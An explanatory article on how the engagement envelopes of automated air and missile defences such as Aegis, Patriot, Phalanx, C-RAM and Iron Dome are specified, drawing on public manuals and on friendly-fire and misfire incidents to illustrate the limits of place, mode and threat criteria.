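# How engagement envelopes of automated air and missile defences are specified

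## What an engagement envelope is and why air defences need one

An engagement envelope is the set of conditions under which an air or missile defence may fire. They cover where the target is, how it moves, what it is and who it belongs to, as well as conditions on the defence itself, such as its operating mode and the orders in force. Warships and missile batteries need these limits because some can complete an engagement without a human deciding on each shot, often in airspace that holds far more airliners and friendly aircraft than attackers. Commanders therefore decide in advance what the computer may shoot at.

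Most of the public evidence concerns a few systems. Aegis, the combat system of the US Navy's cruisers and destroyers, has been at sea since 1983. It connects missiles and guns to a central computer and a radar. The radar can track more than 100 targets while searching and guiding missiles, according to the U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021). Patriot is the US Army's main ground-based counterpart. The Army designed it to shoot down aircraft and later adapted it to intercept ballistic missiles. Eighteen countries operate it, according to *Patriot*, a reference page by CSIS, a Washington research institute. A battery has one radar, a control station on a truck and up to eight launchers, and normally works under a battalion headquarters.

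Phalanx is a ship's last-resort defence, a 20 mm gun with its own radars. It fires 4,500 rounds a minute from a 1,550-round magazine, enough for about 20 seconds, and the U.S. Navy's *MK 15* (2021) describes it as doing every step from search to damage check by itself. C-RAM (counter-rocket, artillery and mortar) uses the same gun on land to protect bases. The U.S. Army's *Counter-Rocket, Artillery, Mortar (C-RAM)/Indirect Fire Protection Capability (IFPC)* traces it to a 2004 request from commanders in Iraq and describes how it connects the gun to separate radars and to alarms that send people to shelter. Iron Dome, in use since March 2011, is Israel's defence against short-range rockets and shells. According to DW's *How Israel's air defense system works*, a battery has a radar, a control centre and three or four launchers with 20 missiles each.

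### From echo to shot

All five follow the same chain of steps. William Bath, an engineer at the Johns Hopkins laboratory that advises the US Navy on these systems, groups the steps into detect, control and engage. Bath (2020) explains in *Overview of Platforms and Combat Systems* that the radar's separate measurements are of little use until the computer works out which ones belong together. It links those that could come from one object into a track, its record of that object's position, speed, heading and history. Each track should correspond to one real object, but objects flying close together can cause the computer to link measurements incorrectly, and interference between radars can create a track for an object that doesn't exist.

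Even a good track consists of estimates. Every measurement has some error, so the computer smooths the series, and Bath describes the resulting trade-off. Heavy smoothing gives a steady speed and heading but copes badly with a target that turns, while light smoothing follows the turn but lets more of the error through. The estimates improve as the target comes closer, but less time remains to use them.

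The system then classifies the track, judging what kind of object it is (an aircraft, a cruise missile, a ballistic missile or perhaps only debris), and identifies it, judging whose it is. These judgements are easy to confuse, but a system can get one right and the other wrong. For instance, it can correctly classify a track as a fighter but label a friendly fighter hostile. Part of the evidence on identity comes from IFF (identification friend or foe), a coded radio query that a friendly aircraft's transponder answers. According to the U.S. Army's *Patriot Air Defense System*, a handbook chapter from 2000, a Patriot battery sorts its targets into unknown, friendly and hostile, and may engage a hostile one.

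The decision to fire comes next. In Bath's account, the system compares the track's identity, characteristics and motion with stored rules, then looks for a weapon that can deal with the threat, considering how many of each weapon remain. The radar now concentrates more on this target, because guiding a missile requires a better track than watching an aircraft. A Patriot missile flies toward the target on commands from the ground until its own seeker picks the target up. Phalanx keeps correcting its aim as it fires by measuring how far its rounds miss.

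Last, the system assesses the result and fires again if the target is still coming and there is time. *Phalanx CIWS For Defense Against Rockets, Artillery, and Mortars* (Martin, 2007), a briefing by the gun's manufacturer, divides the whole Phalanx sequence into six stages: search, assign, track, recommend fire, gun fire, and kill assessment. The recommendation to fire, in the fourth stage, can go to a person or straight to the gun.

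The chain described so far does not distinguish what a weapon can hit from what it may hit. Engineers often use "envelope" to mean the volume of sky that a missile or gun can physically cover. *Battle Group Operations*, Phillips's 1981 overview of naval air defence, gives ranges of 2 to 100 nautical miles for a fleet's area-defence missiles and the last 5 miles for a ship's self-defence weapons. The engagement envelope, which covers what the weapon may hit, lies inside that volume and is usually much smaller. For example, Iron Dome's missiles could reach many rockets that are going to land in empty fields, but its designers built it to fire only at those that threaten the protected area, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Israel's Iron Dome Anti-Rocket System*.

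### The time budget

Why let a computer make the decision at all? The usual answer is speed, and for a ship under attack by a low-flying missile anyone can check the arithmetic. Radar waves travel in nearly straight lines, so the curve of the earth hides anything low and far away. The atmosphere bends the waves down slightly, which engineers allow for by treating the earth's radius as a third larger than it is. On that assumption a radar at height h₁ first sees a target at height h₂ from a distance of about

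d = 4.12 × (√h₁ + √h₂),

with d in kilometres and the heights in metres. A radar 15 m above the water therefore sees a missile flying at 5 m from about 25 km. At 300 m/s, a little below the speed of sound, the missile covers that distance in about 83 seconds. A taller mast helps less than one might hope: doubling the radar's height to 30 m buys some 22 seconds. A missile at twice the speed of sound cuts the original 83 seconds to about 37.

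Every step of the chain, including the interceptor's flight, has to fit into this interval. Suppose the computer needs 10 seconds to form a firm track, the interceptor averages 600 m/s, checking the result of each shot takes 5 seconds, and the interceptor cannot hit anything closer than Phillips's 2 nautical miles, or 3.7 km. These are round numbers for illustration, not data on any real missile. The table shows the effect of a pause for human deliberation before the first launch. Its last column is calculated for five attacking missiles and a 70% chance that any one shot succeeds.

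| Pause before first launch | First possible intercept | Shots possible at each missile | Chance of stopping all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7 km from the ship | 3 | 87% |
| 30 seconds | 8.7 km | 2 | 62% |
| 60 seconds | none outside 3.7 km | 0 | 0% |

The percentages come from a formula by Bath. If each shot destroys its target with probability p and each of T attackers faces L shots, the chance of destroying them all is [1 − (1 − p)^L]^T. The formula assumes that the shots are independent, which is more plausible for the layers of different weapons Bath applies it to. Three missiles of the same type may all miss for the same reason, so the first row overstates the defence's chances. Even so, delay clearly weakens the defence. If the ship takes half a minute to decide, it loses one of its three chances to shoot, and if it takes a full minute, it has only its gun left.

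Phillips considers an easier case, in which the fleet detects a missile at 100 nautical miles and the missile flies at three times the speed of sound. Even then, the fleet has only about three minutes for some dozen operations, from establishing the track to firing a second time. A large attack could require several dozen such sequences at once. According to slides from a course on the MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) site, the whole flight of one Iraqi type of ballistic missile lasts three to four minutes. In *Patriot Wars*, John Hawley (2017), an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, judges ballistic missile engagements too complex and too short for a person to take a direct part in every step. He does not extend this judgment to aircraft, against which his team's early studies found Patriot's automatic logic too brittle, meaning that it could not reliably handle unusual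 or ambiguous situations.

A shortage of time is a good reason to automate engagement against some targets but not others, and both kinds may appear in the same radar picture. An envelope is the practical solution because it lets people make their judgement earlier, when they have time, and limits what the computer can do in the seconds that remain.

### Manual, semi-automatic, automatic

How much an air defence system relies on its envelope depends on its operating mode. In manual mode, an operator uses the computer's air picture to pick the target, assign a weapon and fire. In semi-automatic mode, the computer prepares the engagement, but the system fires only after a human authorises it. In automatic mode, the system fires at any track that meets its criteria unless a human stops it.

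Semi-automatic and automatic modes can look almost identical to the operator, because the computer does the same work and shows the same symbols on the same screen. But if the operator is distracted, puzzled or slow to act, the system can still fire in automatic mode, whereas in semi-automatic mode it cannot.

Air defence systems differ in how they divide control between people and machines. *Meaning-less human control* (2021), a report by the British campaign group Drone Wars, describes air defences in general as having a manual and an automatic mode. Patriot has a semi-automatic mode and an automatic one, which it inherited from an older system against nuclear missiles. Aegis has four settings. According to The Conversation, soldiers in Iron Dome's control centre choose which rockets to intercept. Phalanx can work with a person in the loop, alone, or as part of a larger system. Martin's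 briefing calls Phalanx "autonomous" when it works alone, but Patriot crews use the word for a battery that has lost contact with its headquarters.

Hawley's main complaint about Patriot's automatic mode is that it is nearly all-or-nothing, and operators have few chances to steer an engagement once it has started. When a system works this way, what it does in an engagement depends almost entirely on the conditions set beforehand.

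### The envelope as a rule

One can write those conditions as a single rule. The defence may fire on a track only if all of the following hold at the same moment:

- the track's position lies inside the permitted area;
- its motion (speed, height, heading) fits an attack;
- its class is one that the defence may engage;
- the system has not identified it as a friend;
- the mode allows the shot, which in semi-automatic mode includes an operator's consent;
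- the unit holds authority to engage, from a commander entitled to give it, and that authority has not lapsed;
- the firing inhibit, a switch or setting that blocks launch whatever the software decides, is off.

The rule is divided among software, switch positions, and orders that the crew has on paper or has to remember, and no console displays it in this form. The first four conditions apply to the track, which is the computer's record of the object in the sky, not to the object itself. If the track is wrong, even a perfectly drafted rule will give the wrong answer.

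In an example with invented numbers, a ship's envelope covers tracks within 20 km, below 100 m and approaching faster than 250 m/s that the computer classes as cruise missiles and that have given no friendly IFF reply. The ship is in automatic mode, the captain has given authority, and the inhibit is off. An airliner at 10,000 m fails the height and class conditions, so the system would not engage it. A friendly fighter returning low and fast with a broken transponder meets the position, motion and identity conditions, since the computer has no evidence that it is a friend. Only the class condition could exclude the fighter, but the computer judges class partly from speed and height, and the fighter's speed and height resemble a missile's.

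Adding a condition can only narrow an envelope, because every track that meets the longer list of conditions also meets the shorter one. A return corridor in which the ship may not fire would save the fighter, as long as the pilot stays in it. Loosening a condition, such as raising the ceiling from 100 m to 1,000 m, widens the envelope because more tracks qualify. The wording of a condition also matters, since "not identified as a friend" admits every unknown track, whereas "identified as hostile", the test in the Army's handbook, excludes them.

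Each condition added to an envelope raises the chance that a real attacker gets through. If an incoming missile passes each of seven tests 98 times in 100, and the tests' errors are independent, it will pass all seven only about 87 times in 100. An envelope can therefore fail by permitting too few shots as well as too many. In the MIT slides' crude comparison of the two failures, a missile that the crew lets through could kill thousands of people, while a shot at a friendly aircraft would kill fewer than ten.

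That comparison leaves out how often each opportunity for error comes up. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed Patriot's part in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. It counted nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles amid some 41,000 coalition flights, and estimated that Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. Even one mistake per million observations would produce a few wrong targets in such a campaign. Patriot shot down two allied aircraft, killing three crew members, after the system had classified one as an anti-radiation missile (which homes on radar emissions) and the other as a ballistic missile. The board called the operating protocol "largely automatic", which suits heavy missile attacks but not airspace full of friendly aircraft. After the second loss, Hawley reports, the Air Force went to the other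 extreme and let Patriot units fire only with its specific authorisation, for which ballistic missiles often leave too little time. He thinks it was lucky that no more ballistic missiles came.

The numbers that governed those shots are not public. The board published a short summary and kept its full report classified. The U.S. Army's *Patriot Battalion and Battery Operations*, a public field manual from 1997, refers readers to a separate secret manual for the system's capabilities and planning data. Outsiders have to reconstruct envelopes from procedural manuals, official inquiries and accidents. This evidence overrepresents failures, because shooting down an airliner or an allied jet brings an inquiry, while a limit that prevents a wrong shot seldom leaves a public record.

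## Limits of place: sectors, altitudes, corridors and defended areas

Position is the condition a defence can check most directly, because the radar measures it, while the computer has to infer what an object is and whose it is. Each radar measurement gives a bearing, a distance and an angle above the horizon, and the simplest limits apply to those numbers. A sector is a span of bearings, such as from 300° through north to 060°. A range gate sets a minimum and maximum distance, and an altitude gate sets a floor and a ceiling. Together they define a wedge of sky, and the defence may fire only at tracks inside it.

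The sector a radar searches can differ from the sector in which the weapon may fire. Patriot's radar does not rotate, so the crew partly determines its search sector when they park it. According to a 1987 U.S. Army manual, a Patriot battery then searches a designated volume of airspace. An object outside that volume produces no track, so the other limits never apply to it. Firing limits narrow the envelope further. According to *Description for Phalanx*, a page on the naval weapons reference site NavWeaps, a 1988 version of the gun in automatic control ranks the first six threats it detects at about 9,100 m and engages at about 3,600 m.

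Measurement error makes all these limits imprecise. The computer works out a track's height from its distance and angle, and the effect of a small error in the angle grows with distance. With an error of 0.2° (an invented figure), an object 40 km away appears 140 m higher or lower than it is. If the ceiling is 100 m, this height error is larger than the whole permitted band. At 5 km, the same angular error changes the calculated height by only 17 m.

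A target flying at 250 m/s covers 3.75 km during a 15-second interceptor flight, so it may be inside the permitted area when the interceptor launches and outside it when the two meet. To keep interceptions out of a given volume of airspace, a commander has to limit the predicted intercept point as well as the target's present position.

### Gun cut-outs

The mounting of a ship's gun limits where it can point. According to NavWeaps, Phalanx turns about 150° to either side of its centre line, which leaves a 60° wedge behind the mount that it cannot cover. The current version can point from 25° below the horizontal to 85° above it. Cruisers and destroyers usually carry two mounts, so that one can cover the area the other cannot.

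Within that arc, a cut-out stops the gun from firing while the barrel points at the ship's own masts, funnels or antennas. The cut-out is in effect a table of the lowest safe firing elevation at each bearing of the mount. Older naval guns carried the table as a shaped metal cam that opened the firing circuit, and a digital mount can hold it in software. The gun can keep tracking a target as it passes behind the mast, but it fires again only when the barrel is clear.

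Unlike most other limits in the envelope, cut-outs restrict the direction of fire regardless of the target. They can be exact because the gun and the mast are fixed to the same hull. If the ship turns 40°, the forbidden arc turns with it, whereas a sector defined by compass bearings stays where it was. A cut-out does not protect another ship 3 km away, because that ship has no fixed position relative to the gun and so cannot be included in the table.

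### Zones and corridors

Friendly aircraft and neighbouring units need limits that several commands share. In the US system, as the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Airspace Control* (2014) sets it out, the joint force commander normally gives one air officer three jobs: running the air operations, defending the area against air attack, and controlling its airspace. An airspace control plan lays down the standing procedures. An airspace control order then gives the details of particular zones and routes, either on its own or as part of the order that assigns missions to aircraft. The U.S. Army's airspace manual sorts these measures into types, among them air defence areas, corridors and restricted operations zones. The ones that matter most to a missile battery are these:

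| Measure | What planners specify | Usual effect on a missile battery |
|---|---|---|
| Missile engagement zone | An area with a floor and a ceiling | The battery has the job of engaging attackers there, within its other limits |
| Fighter engagement zone | An area with a floor and a ceiling | Fighters have that job, and the battery leaves targets to them |
| Minimum-risk route | A line of points with a width and heights | The battery withholds fire from aircraft that follow it |
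| Restricted operations zone | A volume reserved for one activity | Other users stay out unless they have coordinated with the controller |
| Coordinating altitude | A height | Different users work above and below it |

A hypothetical corridor is 10 km wide, lies between 1,500 m and 3,000 m, and is open from 06:00 to 08:00. For each track, the computer checks whether the aircraft is within 5 km of the centre line, between those heights and within those hours. A pilot who comes home 6 km off the line, or at 08:10, counts as outside the corridor. The corridor must be wide enough to allow for both the pilot's navigation error and the radar's tracking error. But a wide corridor is easier for an attacker to discover and fly down, particularly if it stays in the same place for days. Because flying in the corridor also counts as evidence that an aircraft is friendly, an attacker who discovers it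 could be mistaken for a friendly aircraft.

The Joint Chiefs distinguish two ways of controlling airspace. Positive control means that sensors locate each aircraft in real time and a controller stays in contact with it. Procedural control relies, in the words of the U.S. Air Force's *Airspace Control System*, on "previously agreed to and promulgated orders and procedures". A corridor is a procedural measure. Its great advantage is that it works even when a radio is broken, but only if the pilot and the battery are using the same edition of the order. The battery applies a corridor only after someone has entered the coordinates correctly, and continues to apply it until someone removes them.

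People can also misunderstand what a zone guarantees. Shafer and Pope, two US airspace planners who had taught and used these measures for years, admit that for much of their careers they thought a restricted operations zone protected the aircraft circling inside it from other people's fire. If specialists could be mistaken, a battery crew could be too. The current rules are harder to examine because ALSSA's *Airspace Control* (2023), the manual that the four US services share, has restricted distribution.

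The joint doctrine requires procedures that protect friendly, civil and neutral aircraft, but it also requires that air defence units have the freedom to engage hostile ones. The force commander sets an acceptable level of risk, and "high risk" means putting the mission ahead of preserving resources. The amount of room a corridor gives aircraft may therefore vary from one campaign to another.

### Iron Dome and the predicted point of impact

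All the limits so far concern where the target is. Iron Dome also needs a limit on where the target is going. It predicts each rocket's landing point, compares it with the areas its operators have chosen to defend, and ignores rockets bound for empty fields. The prediction is possible because an unguided rocket cannot change course once its motor burns out. The same is true of the simpler ballistic missiles, which are powered only in the first part of their flight, according to the U.S. Army's 1997 Patriot manual. A cruise missile or a drone is powered throughout its flight and can turn, so its current heading is a poor guide to where it will come down.

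Here is a simplified version with invented numbers. The radar picks up a rocket just after burnout at a height h of 2,000 m. It is moving forward at 250 m/s and still climbing at a speed v of 150 m/s. If we ignore air resistance and take g as 9.81 m/s², the time until it reaches the ground is

t = [v + √(v² + 2gh)] / g = 40.6 seconds.

In that time it travels 250 × 40.6, or about 10,155 m. Suppose the edge of the defended town is 10,500 m ahead. The predicted impact point is 345 m short of the town, in the fields, so the system does not fire.

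Suppose the radar's estimates of the forward and vertical speeds each have a typical error (one standard deviation) of 5 m/s. The error in forward speed shifts the impact point by about 203 m. The error in vertical speed changes the flight time by 0.8 seconds, which shifts the impact point by about 204 m. If the two errors are independent, their combined effect is a shift of √(203² + 204²), or roughly 290 m. The rocket predicted to land 345 m outside the town then has about a 12% chance of landing inside it, assuming the errors are normally distributed.

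The operators can deal with this by moving the boundary outwards. To keep the chance that an ignored rocket lands in the town at 1% or less, they would also have to defend a strip 670 m wide around it. They would then use extra interceptors on rockets heading for the strip, most of which would have landed harmlessly. Alternatively, they can wait until ten seconds before impact, when the same speed errors shift the predicted impact point by only about 70 m. A strip of about 165 m would then be enough, but an interceptor may no longer have time to reach the rocket. Real predictions also have to allow for air resistance, which the computer estimates from how the tracked rocket slows down.

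People also set the boundary by deciding what to defend. For Patriot units protecting an army's landing area, the 1997 manual lists likely enemy targets such as seaports, airfields, headquarters and supply depots. The impact-point test also assumes that the object is a rocket. In 2018 Iron Dome fired at machine-gun bullets, to which a rocket's impact point does not apply.

Iron Dome's test concerns where the attacking rocket would land. The calculation above does not predict where the interceptor, or the wreckage of both, would fall, so the test does not cover every danger on the ground.

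### C-RAM

A C-RAM gun stands on a base, often with helicopters overhead and a town beyond the fence, and it fires up through the helicopters' airspace and out over the town. Before it fires, somebody has to know that the air in front of it is clear of aircraft. The method is to divide the sky into sectors, open or close each one as aircraft come and go, and let the gun fire only into open ones. Public sources give few details of the procedure, but the minimum size of an open sector can be roughly estimated from the geometry.

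According to NavWeaps, one type of C-RAM round is effective against mortar shells out to 2,000 m and takes 3.69 seconds to travel that far. A helicopter at 70 m/s flies about 260 m in that time. A sector only just clear when the gun opens fire may therefore not be clear when the rounds arrive, so controllers need a margin of at least that distance on each side. The sector must also extend past the mortar shell to the distance at which the rounds stop being dangerous. Closing a sector protects the helicopter but leaves people on the base exposed to any shell from that direction.

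The ammunition sets that outer distance. The naval gun fires solid tungsten darts, which fall into the sea if they miss but would fall on streets if fired over land. C-RAM therefore uses explosive rounds that destroy themselves in the air if they hit nothing. The tracer in the base of the round burns down and sets off the charge, so small fragments fall instead of whole projectiles. This reduces the danger but cannot remove it. At 4,500 rounds a minute, a two-second burst contains 150 rounds. If one in a hundred failed to explode (again an invented rate), each burst would drop one or two live rounds outside the base.

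### Where missed rounds go

In peacetime, armed forces separately limit where every round may land. On U.S. Army ranges, each weapon has a danger zone, and commanders may shrink it only if terrain, barriers or other factors make the smaller zone safe. Where a zone extends past the edge of the range, they must show that projectiles, dangerous fragments and ricochets will stay on land under military control. Such limits can prevent a lot of training. The Los Angeles Times (1992) described the cruiser USS Princeton spending much of an afternoon looking for a safe place to fire at target drones and never getting to fire. The Army's range regulation, which the U.S. Marine Corps shares, is only advisory for deployed units in combat.

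The Phalanx gun shows why where rounds land needs a separate limit. NavWeaps gives the gun's maximum effective range as 1,490 m and the distance its rounds travel, at an elevation of 45°, as 5,500 m. A round that misses can therefore hit something at nearly four times the effective range. According to *From a contemporary news report* (1989), a press item preserved on a memorial website, projectiles or shrapnel from the Phalanx of USS El Paso hit two men aboard USS Iwo Jima during gunnery practice off Virginia in October 1989. One of them, Lieutenant Commander Timothy Kirtley, the Iwo Jima's navigator, died.

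Something similar happened in combat on 25 February 1991, when the battleship USS Missouri was shelling an Iraqi-held island off Kuwait. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Friendly-fire Incidents* gives the official version. Iraq fired an anti-ship missile, and the British destroyer HMS Gloucester shot it down. During the engagement, Missouri released chaff, clouds of metallic strips that act as a radar decoy. The frigate USS Jarrett was two to three miles away, and its Phalanx gun, which was in automatic mode, fired a short burst at the chaff. Missouri's former executive officer estimated that four rounds hit the battleship. Most had lost their energy and bounced off. One went through a bulkhead and a guest cabin, but nobody was hurt.

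The War Zone's *Battleship Missouri's Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video* puts the burst later that afternoon. In this version, Gloucester had already left, and another British ship had mistaken smoke on shore for a missile launch. The chaff came down between Missouri and Jarrett, and Jarrett's gun was already set to engage automatically. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DU Use in the Gulf War* connects the burst with a real missile launch, as the department's other account does, but puts the number of rounds fired at four or five. If so, nearly every round hit a ship at least two miles away. It seems more likely that somebody confused the number of hits with the number of rounds fired, since at 3,000 rounds a minute the gun fires five in a tenth of a second.

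The accounts agree on the relevant points. The Pentagon wrote that the gun "malfunctioned", but its limits may have been at fault, since chaff reflects radar well and may have met the gun's criteria. Missouri, which was never the target, was beyond the gun's effective range but within reach of its rounds, and Jarrett's cut-outs protected only Jarrett. A closed sector in Missouri's direction would have prevented the hits, but it would also have stopped the gun from engaging a real missile on that side, and the crew would have had to keep moving the sector as the ships changed position.

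### The A-6 and its towed target

On 4 June 1996, during an exercise west of Hawaii, a US A-6 attack aircraft was towing a target past the Japanese destroyer Yuugiri for Phalanx gun practice. The gun shot down the aircraft instead of the target. Both crew members ejected, and a boat from the destroyer picked them up.

The Virginian-Pilot's *Japan Accidentally Downs U.S. Fighter* (1996) quoted a Japanese navy official who thought a mechanical problem might have caused the shootdown, and the ships in the exercise stopped using live ammunition. In October, the newspaper's *Human Error Cited in Downing of Navy Plane by Japanese* (1996) reported that the Japanese inquiry had instead blamed the crew. It found that the gunnery officer ordered the gun to fire before anyone had contacted the aircraft to confirm its position, and it faulted the captain for not noticing the mistake.

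The crew's room for error depended on the length of the tow, and the sources disagree widely about it. The War Zone's *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane* gives the aircraft's speed as 340 knots (175 m/s) and its height as 700 feet. US officials put the target about 2.5 miles behind it, while a Japanese defence official said the cable was just 100 metres long. The unofficial Aviation Safety Network's *ASN Wikibase Occurrence # 57173* gives 5.5 to 6 km. At 340 knots, the target would have been 23 seconds behind the aircraft on the American figure, half a minute or more on the unofficial one, and 0.6 seconds on the Japanese one. A crew can comfortably wait for the aircraft to pass if the gap is 23 seconds, but not if it is 0.6 seconds. No sector that a crew sets by hand could separate an aircraft and a target that close together.

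A limit of place should therefore have protected the A-6, but it existed only as a step in a procedure, which was to confirm the aircraft's position before firing. The gun's criteria did not distinguish the target from the aircraft, since both were approaching low and fast on nearly the same course. When the order to fire came too early, the aircraft was the first object to meet those criteria, and the gun fired at it accurately. A sector or range gate entered in the gun's computer would not have depended on the officer remembering to check, though someone would still have had to set it correctly.

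### Bahrain, 9 March 2026

The most destructive of these cases is also the most disputed. Early on 9 March 2026, ten days into the US-Israeli war with Iran, an explosion over the Mahazza neighbourhood on Bahrain's Sitra island injured 32 people and damaged about 60 homes. That day, US Central Command blamed an Iranian drone and called reports of a failed Patriot a "LIE". On 21 March, answering questions for *Patriot missile involved in Bahrain blast likely US-operated, analysis finds* (Landay, Pell and Hartman, 2026), Bahrain's government acknowledged for the first time that a Patriot had been involved. Its spokesperson said that the missile had intercepted a drone in mid-air and saved lives, and denied that it had malfunctioned.

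Lewis, Duitsman and Lair (2026), in *Analysis of Patriot Incident in Bahrain*, reconstructed an interceptor's flight from a video filmed about a kilometre from a Patriot site at Riffa, which they believe the United States operates. The video shows smoke from an earlier interceptor climbing steeply. A second interceptor then flies low to the north-east and disappears behind a building, and there is a flash 1.3 seconds later. At its estimated speed of 1.1 to 1.3 km/s, the missile would have covered 1.4 to 1.7 km in that time, which puts it over the damaged streets. No explosion is heard in the roughly 19 seconds of recording after the flash, which supports this location because the sound would have taken nearly 22 seconds to travel the 7.4 km from those streets to the camera.

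The damage suggested an explosion in the air, at a height of 100 metres or less. The researchers found no crater, but a house about 120 m beyond the main damage, on the missile's line of flight, had fragment holes. They think the explosion probably came from the warhead of a PAC-2, an older type of Patriot interceptor, perhaps with some unburnt fuel. That warhead weighs 84 kg, and they estimate that about 50 kg of it is explosive. They compare it with the Shahed-136, an Iranian drone that carries a 50 kg warhead. The newer PAC-3 has a warhead of about 330 grams.

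Lewis and colleagues considered four explanations. They prefer the first, that the battery fired two interceptors at one target and the second went wrong. The second is that the missile hit a real drone at low altitude, as Bahrain maintains, and the third is that the battery fired at a false track. They think the fourth is unlikely, that the missile missed and fell into the sea while a drone happened to explode over the houses. They argue against a drone partly because nobody has produced drone debris. The missing debris is weaker evidence than the second missile's low path and the fragment damage along its line of flight, because Landay and colleagues could obtain no pictures of missile fragments either, and people in Bahrain were afraid to talk. Three outside specialists who saw the analysis found no reason to dispute it.

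The dispute matters less for the limits of place because, on either account, the target may have met every condition in the envelope. If Bahrain is right, the interception still set off a large warhead above people's homes. If the second interceptor failed, a limit on targets could not have kept it on course. Officials describe such failures as rare, though Landay and colleagues mention a stray Patriot that hit a farm in Qatar in 2007. A false track would have passed a test of position as easily as a real one.

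Debris falls even when an interception succeeds. On 21 November 2026, Kener (2026), in *В Бахрейне упала ракета-перехватчик* ("An interceptor missile fell in Bahrain"), relayed an unconfirmed claim by sources close to Iran that an interceptor had fallen in a residential area. The next day, Bahrain's interior ministry announced that falling shrapnel from interceptions had injured two people, one critically (Asharq Al-Awsat, *Bahrain*, 2026).

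A minimum height for interceptions over housing would have ruled out a deliberate shot at a low drone, or at a low false track, over Mahazza. It would not have stopped a missile that went astray after launch. To prevent that, the commander would have had to move the battery or forbid launches towards the neighbourhood. Either the height limit or the launch restriction would have weakened the defence, because drones often fly low and the island's oil refinery was also under attack that night. Lewis and colleagues still call a deliberate low shot over those houses "irresponsible", arguing that the interceptor endangered the residents as much as the drone did.

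## Threat criteria: how the computer decides that a track is an attack

An airliner, a returning fighter and a cruise missile can all fly through the same permitted volume of sky, so a defence also needs threat criteria to judge whether a track is behaving like an attack. These criteria test the object's motion and any signals it gives off. Because no sensor measures intent, the computer can only compare the track with what a known weapon would do.

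Roe's *An Operational Computer Program to Control Self Defense Surface Missile System Operations* describes the tests in one such program, due for delivery in 1991. The program controls Sea Sparrow, a short-range missile that the United States and 12 other countries put on their ships to stop anti-ship missiles. It examines air tracks labelled unknown or hostile, and every track the system classes as a missile. It identifies threats by their identity, category, position, motion, emissions and closest point of approach, which is the distance at which the object would pass the ship if it held its course.

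If an object is at range r and its course is θ degrees off the direct line to the ship, it will pass the ship at a distance of r sin θ. An aircraft 20 km away and 10° off the line will pass 3.5 km from the ship. If the computer's estimate of the heading is wrong by 3°, the calculated distance changes by about 1 km. An airliner bound for an airport directly behind the ship has a closest point of approach near zero, just as a missile does.

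Each of the other tests also admits some harmless objects:

| Test | What fits an attack | What else fits |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Faster than a set minimum | Fighters and airliners, which fly about as fast as a subsonic missile |
| Closest point of approach | A course that passes near the ship or site | Aircraft returning to a base beside the battery |
| Height | Very low, for a sea-skimming missile | Helicopters, and aircraft about to land |
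| Climb or dive | A descent towards the defence | Aircraft starting their approach to an airfield |
| Emissions | Signals that match a missile's radar | Other radars with similar signals |

The emissions test depends on a threat library, which stores descriptions of known threats. A receiver on the ship detects signals from the radar in an incoming missile's nose and measures features such as their frequency and pulse timing, which are then compared with the library's entries. A match can be strong evidence, but the library covers only weapons that somebody has already observed, and a missile that keeps its radar off cannot be identified this way. The receiver measures direction but not distance, so Roe's program cannot calculate how soon such a threat will arrive and instead puts it in a general priority category.

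Some radars can also detect the flicker that a jet engine's spinning blades add to the echo. Matching this pattern against a library identifies the engine, but very different aircraft may use the same engine.

The program ranks threats with a known distance by the time left to engage each one. It allows for an object's ability to turn, since a missile may not yet be pointing at its target. As a result, it also treats as threats some aircraft that would have passed at a safe distance. If the identification of a chosen target changes to friend, the program cancels the assignment. This correction has to come quickly, because the whole sequence from detection to engagement typically takes 20 to 70 seconds.

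### How ship software screens out false tracks

These tests assume that each track is a real object. But radars also pick up echoes from waves, rain and birds, and a few of these may happen to line up like the path of an incoming missile. Engineers working on the Ship Self-Defense System, software that connects the radars and short-range missiles of US aircraft carriers, therefore required the mean time between false engagements to be "many, many years" (Thomas, Bailey and colleagues, 2001, *SSDS Mk 2 Combat System Integration*).

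The requirement is easier to justify for a whole fleet than for a single ship. Suppose 50 ships run in automatic mode all year. If each ship averages one false engagement a year, the fleet has about one a week. Even at one per ship every 100 years, the fleet has one every two years on average.

The simplest protection against false tracks is to wait for more echoes. A typical tracker reports a track after echoes have appeared where it expected them in four of seven looks. Requiring three in five is quicker, but gives an acceptable rate of false tracks only when there are few stray echoes. The carrier software needs only two echoes if they agree in Doppler shift, the change in frequency that reveals how fast an object is approaching, because two random echoes seldom show the same closing speed. One of the radars can start a track from a single echo when an object is approaching very fast and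 is close to arrival, so the most urgent tracks can begin with less evidence than others.

The software compensates by giving every track a quality score and withholding automatic fire until the score is high enough. The starting score is

Q = log₁₀(1/F),

where F is the number of false tracks per hour that the tracker would expect in the surrounding conditions. A track of a kind that arises falsely once in 1,000 hours therefore starts at 3. If that is too low, the software waits for the next echo and works out the chance that a stray one has landed in the right place:

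P = 1 − (1 − A/G)^N.

Here A is the size of the window where the tracker expects the echo, G is the size of the region around the ship, and N is the number of echoes in that region on each scan. The smaller P is, the more the new echo raises the score.

An example with invented numbers shows how extra echoes delay the decision. If one false track is allowed in 100 years, or 876,000 hours, a track must score about 5.9 to qualify. Suppose it starts at 2, the window covers a ten-thousandth of the region, and there are 200 echoes per scan. P, the chance that at least one of them falls in the window, is then about 2%. If each new echo in the track multiplies the expected rate of false tracks by P, it adds 1.7 to the score, and the track qualifies after three more echoes. In bad weather, with 2,000 echoes per scan, P is 18% and the track qualifies after six. At one look every four seconds, the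 three extra echoes take 12 seconds, and a missile at 300 m/s travels 3.6 km in that time.

Thomas and colleagues say that no tracker can meet the requirement alone, so the radar, the tracker and the engagement software must each remove some of the false tracks. A high score is evidence only that something is there. A friendly aircraft returns real echoes and soon gets a high score, so its safety depends on the other criteria.

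### Rare attackers, common friends

Loosening the threat criteria makes it more likely that a friendly aircraft will match them. Suppose that 1,000 friendly flights a day pass through a battery's sensor coverage, and that each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of meeting the criteria. On average, there will be one false match every 100 days. If designers loosen the criteria and the chance rises to 1 in 10,000, there will be one every 10 days. Over a 30-day campaign, the chance of at least one false match rises from 26% to 95%.

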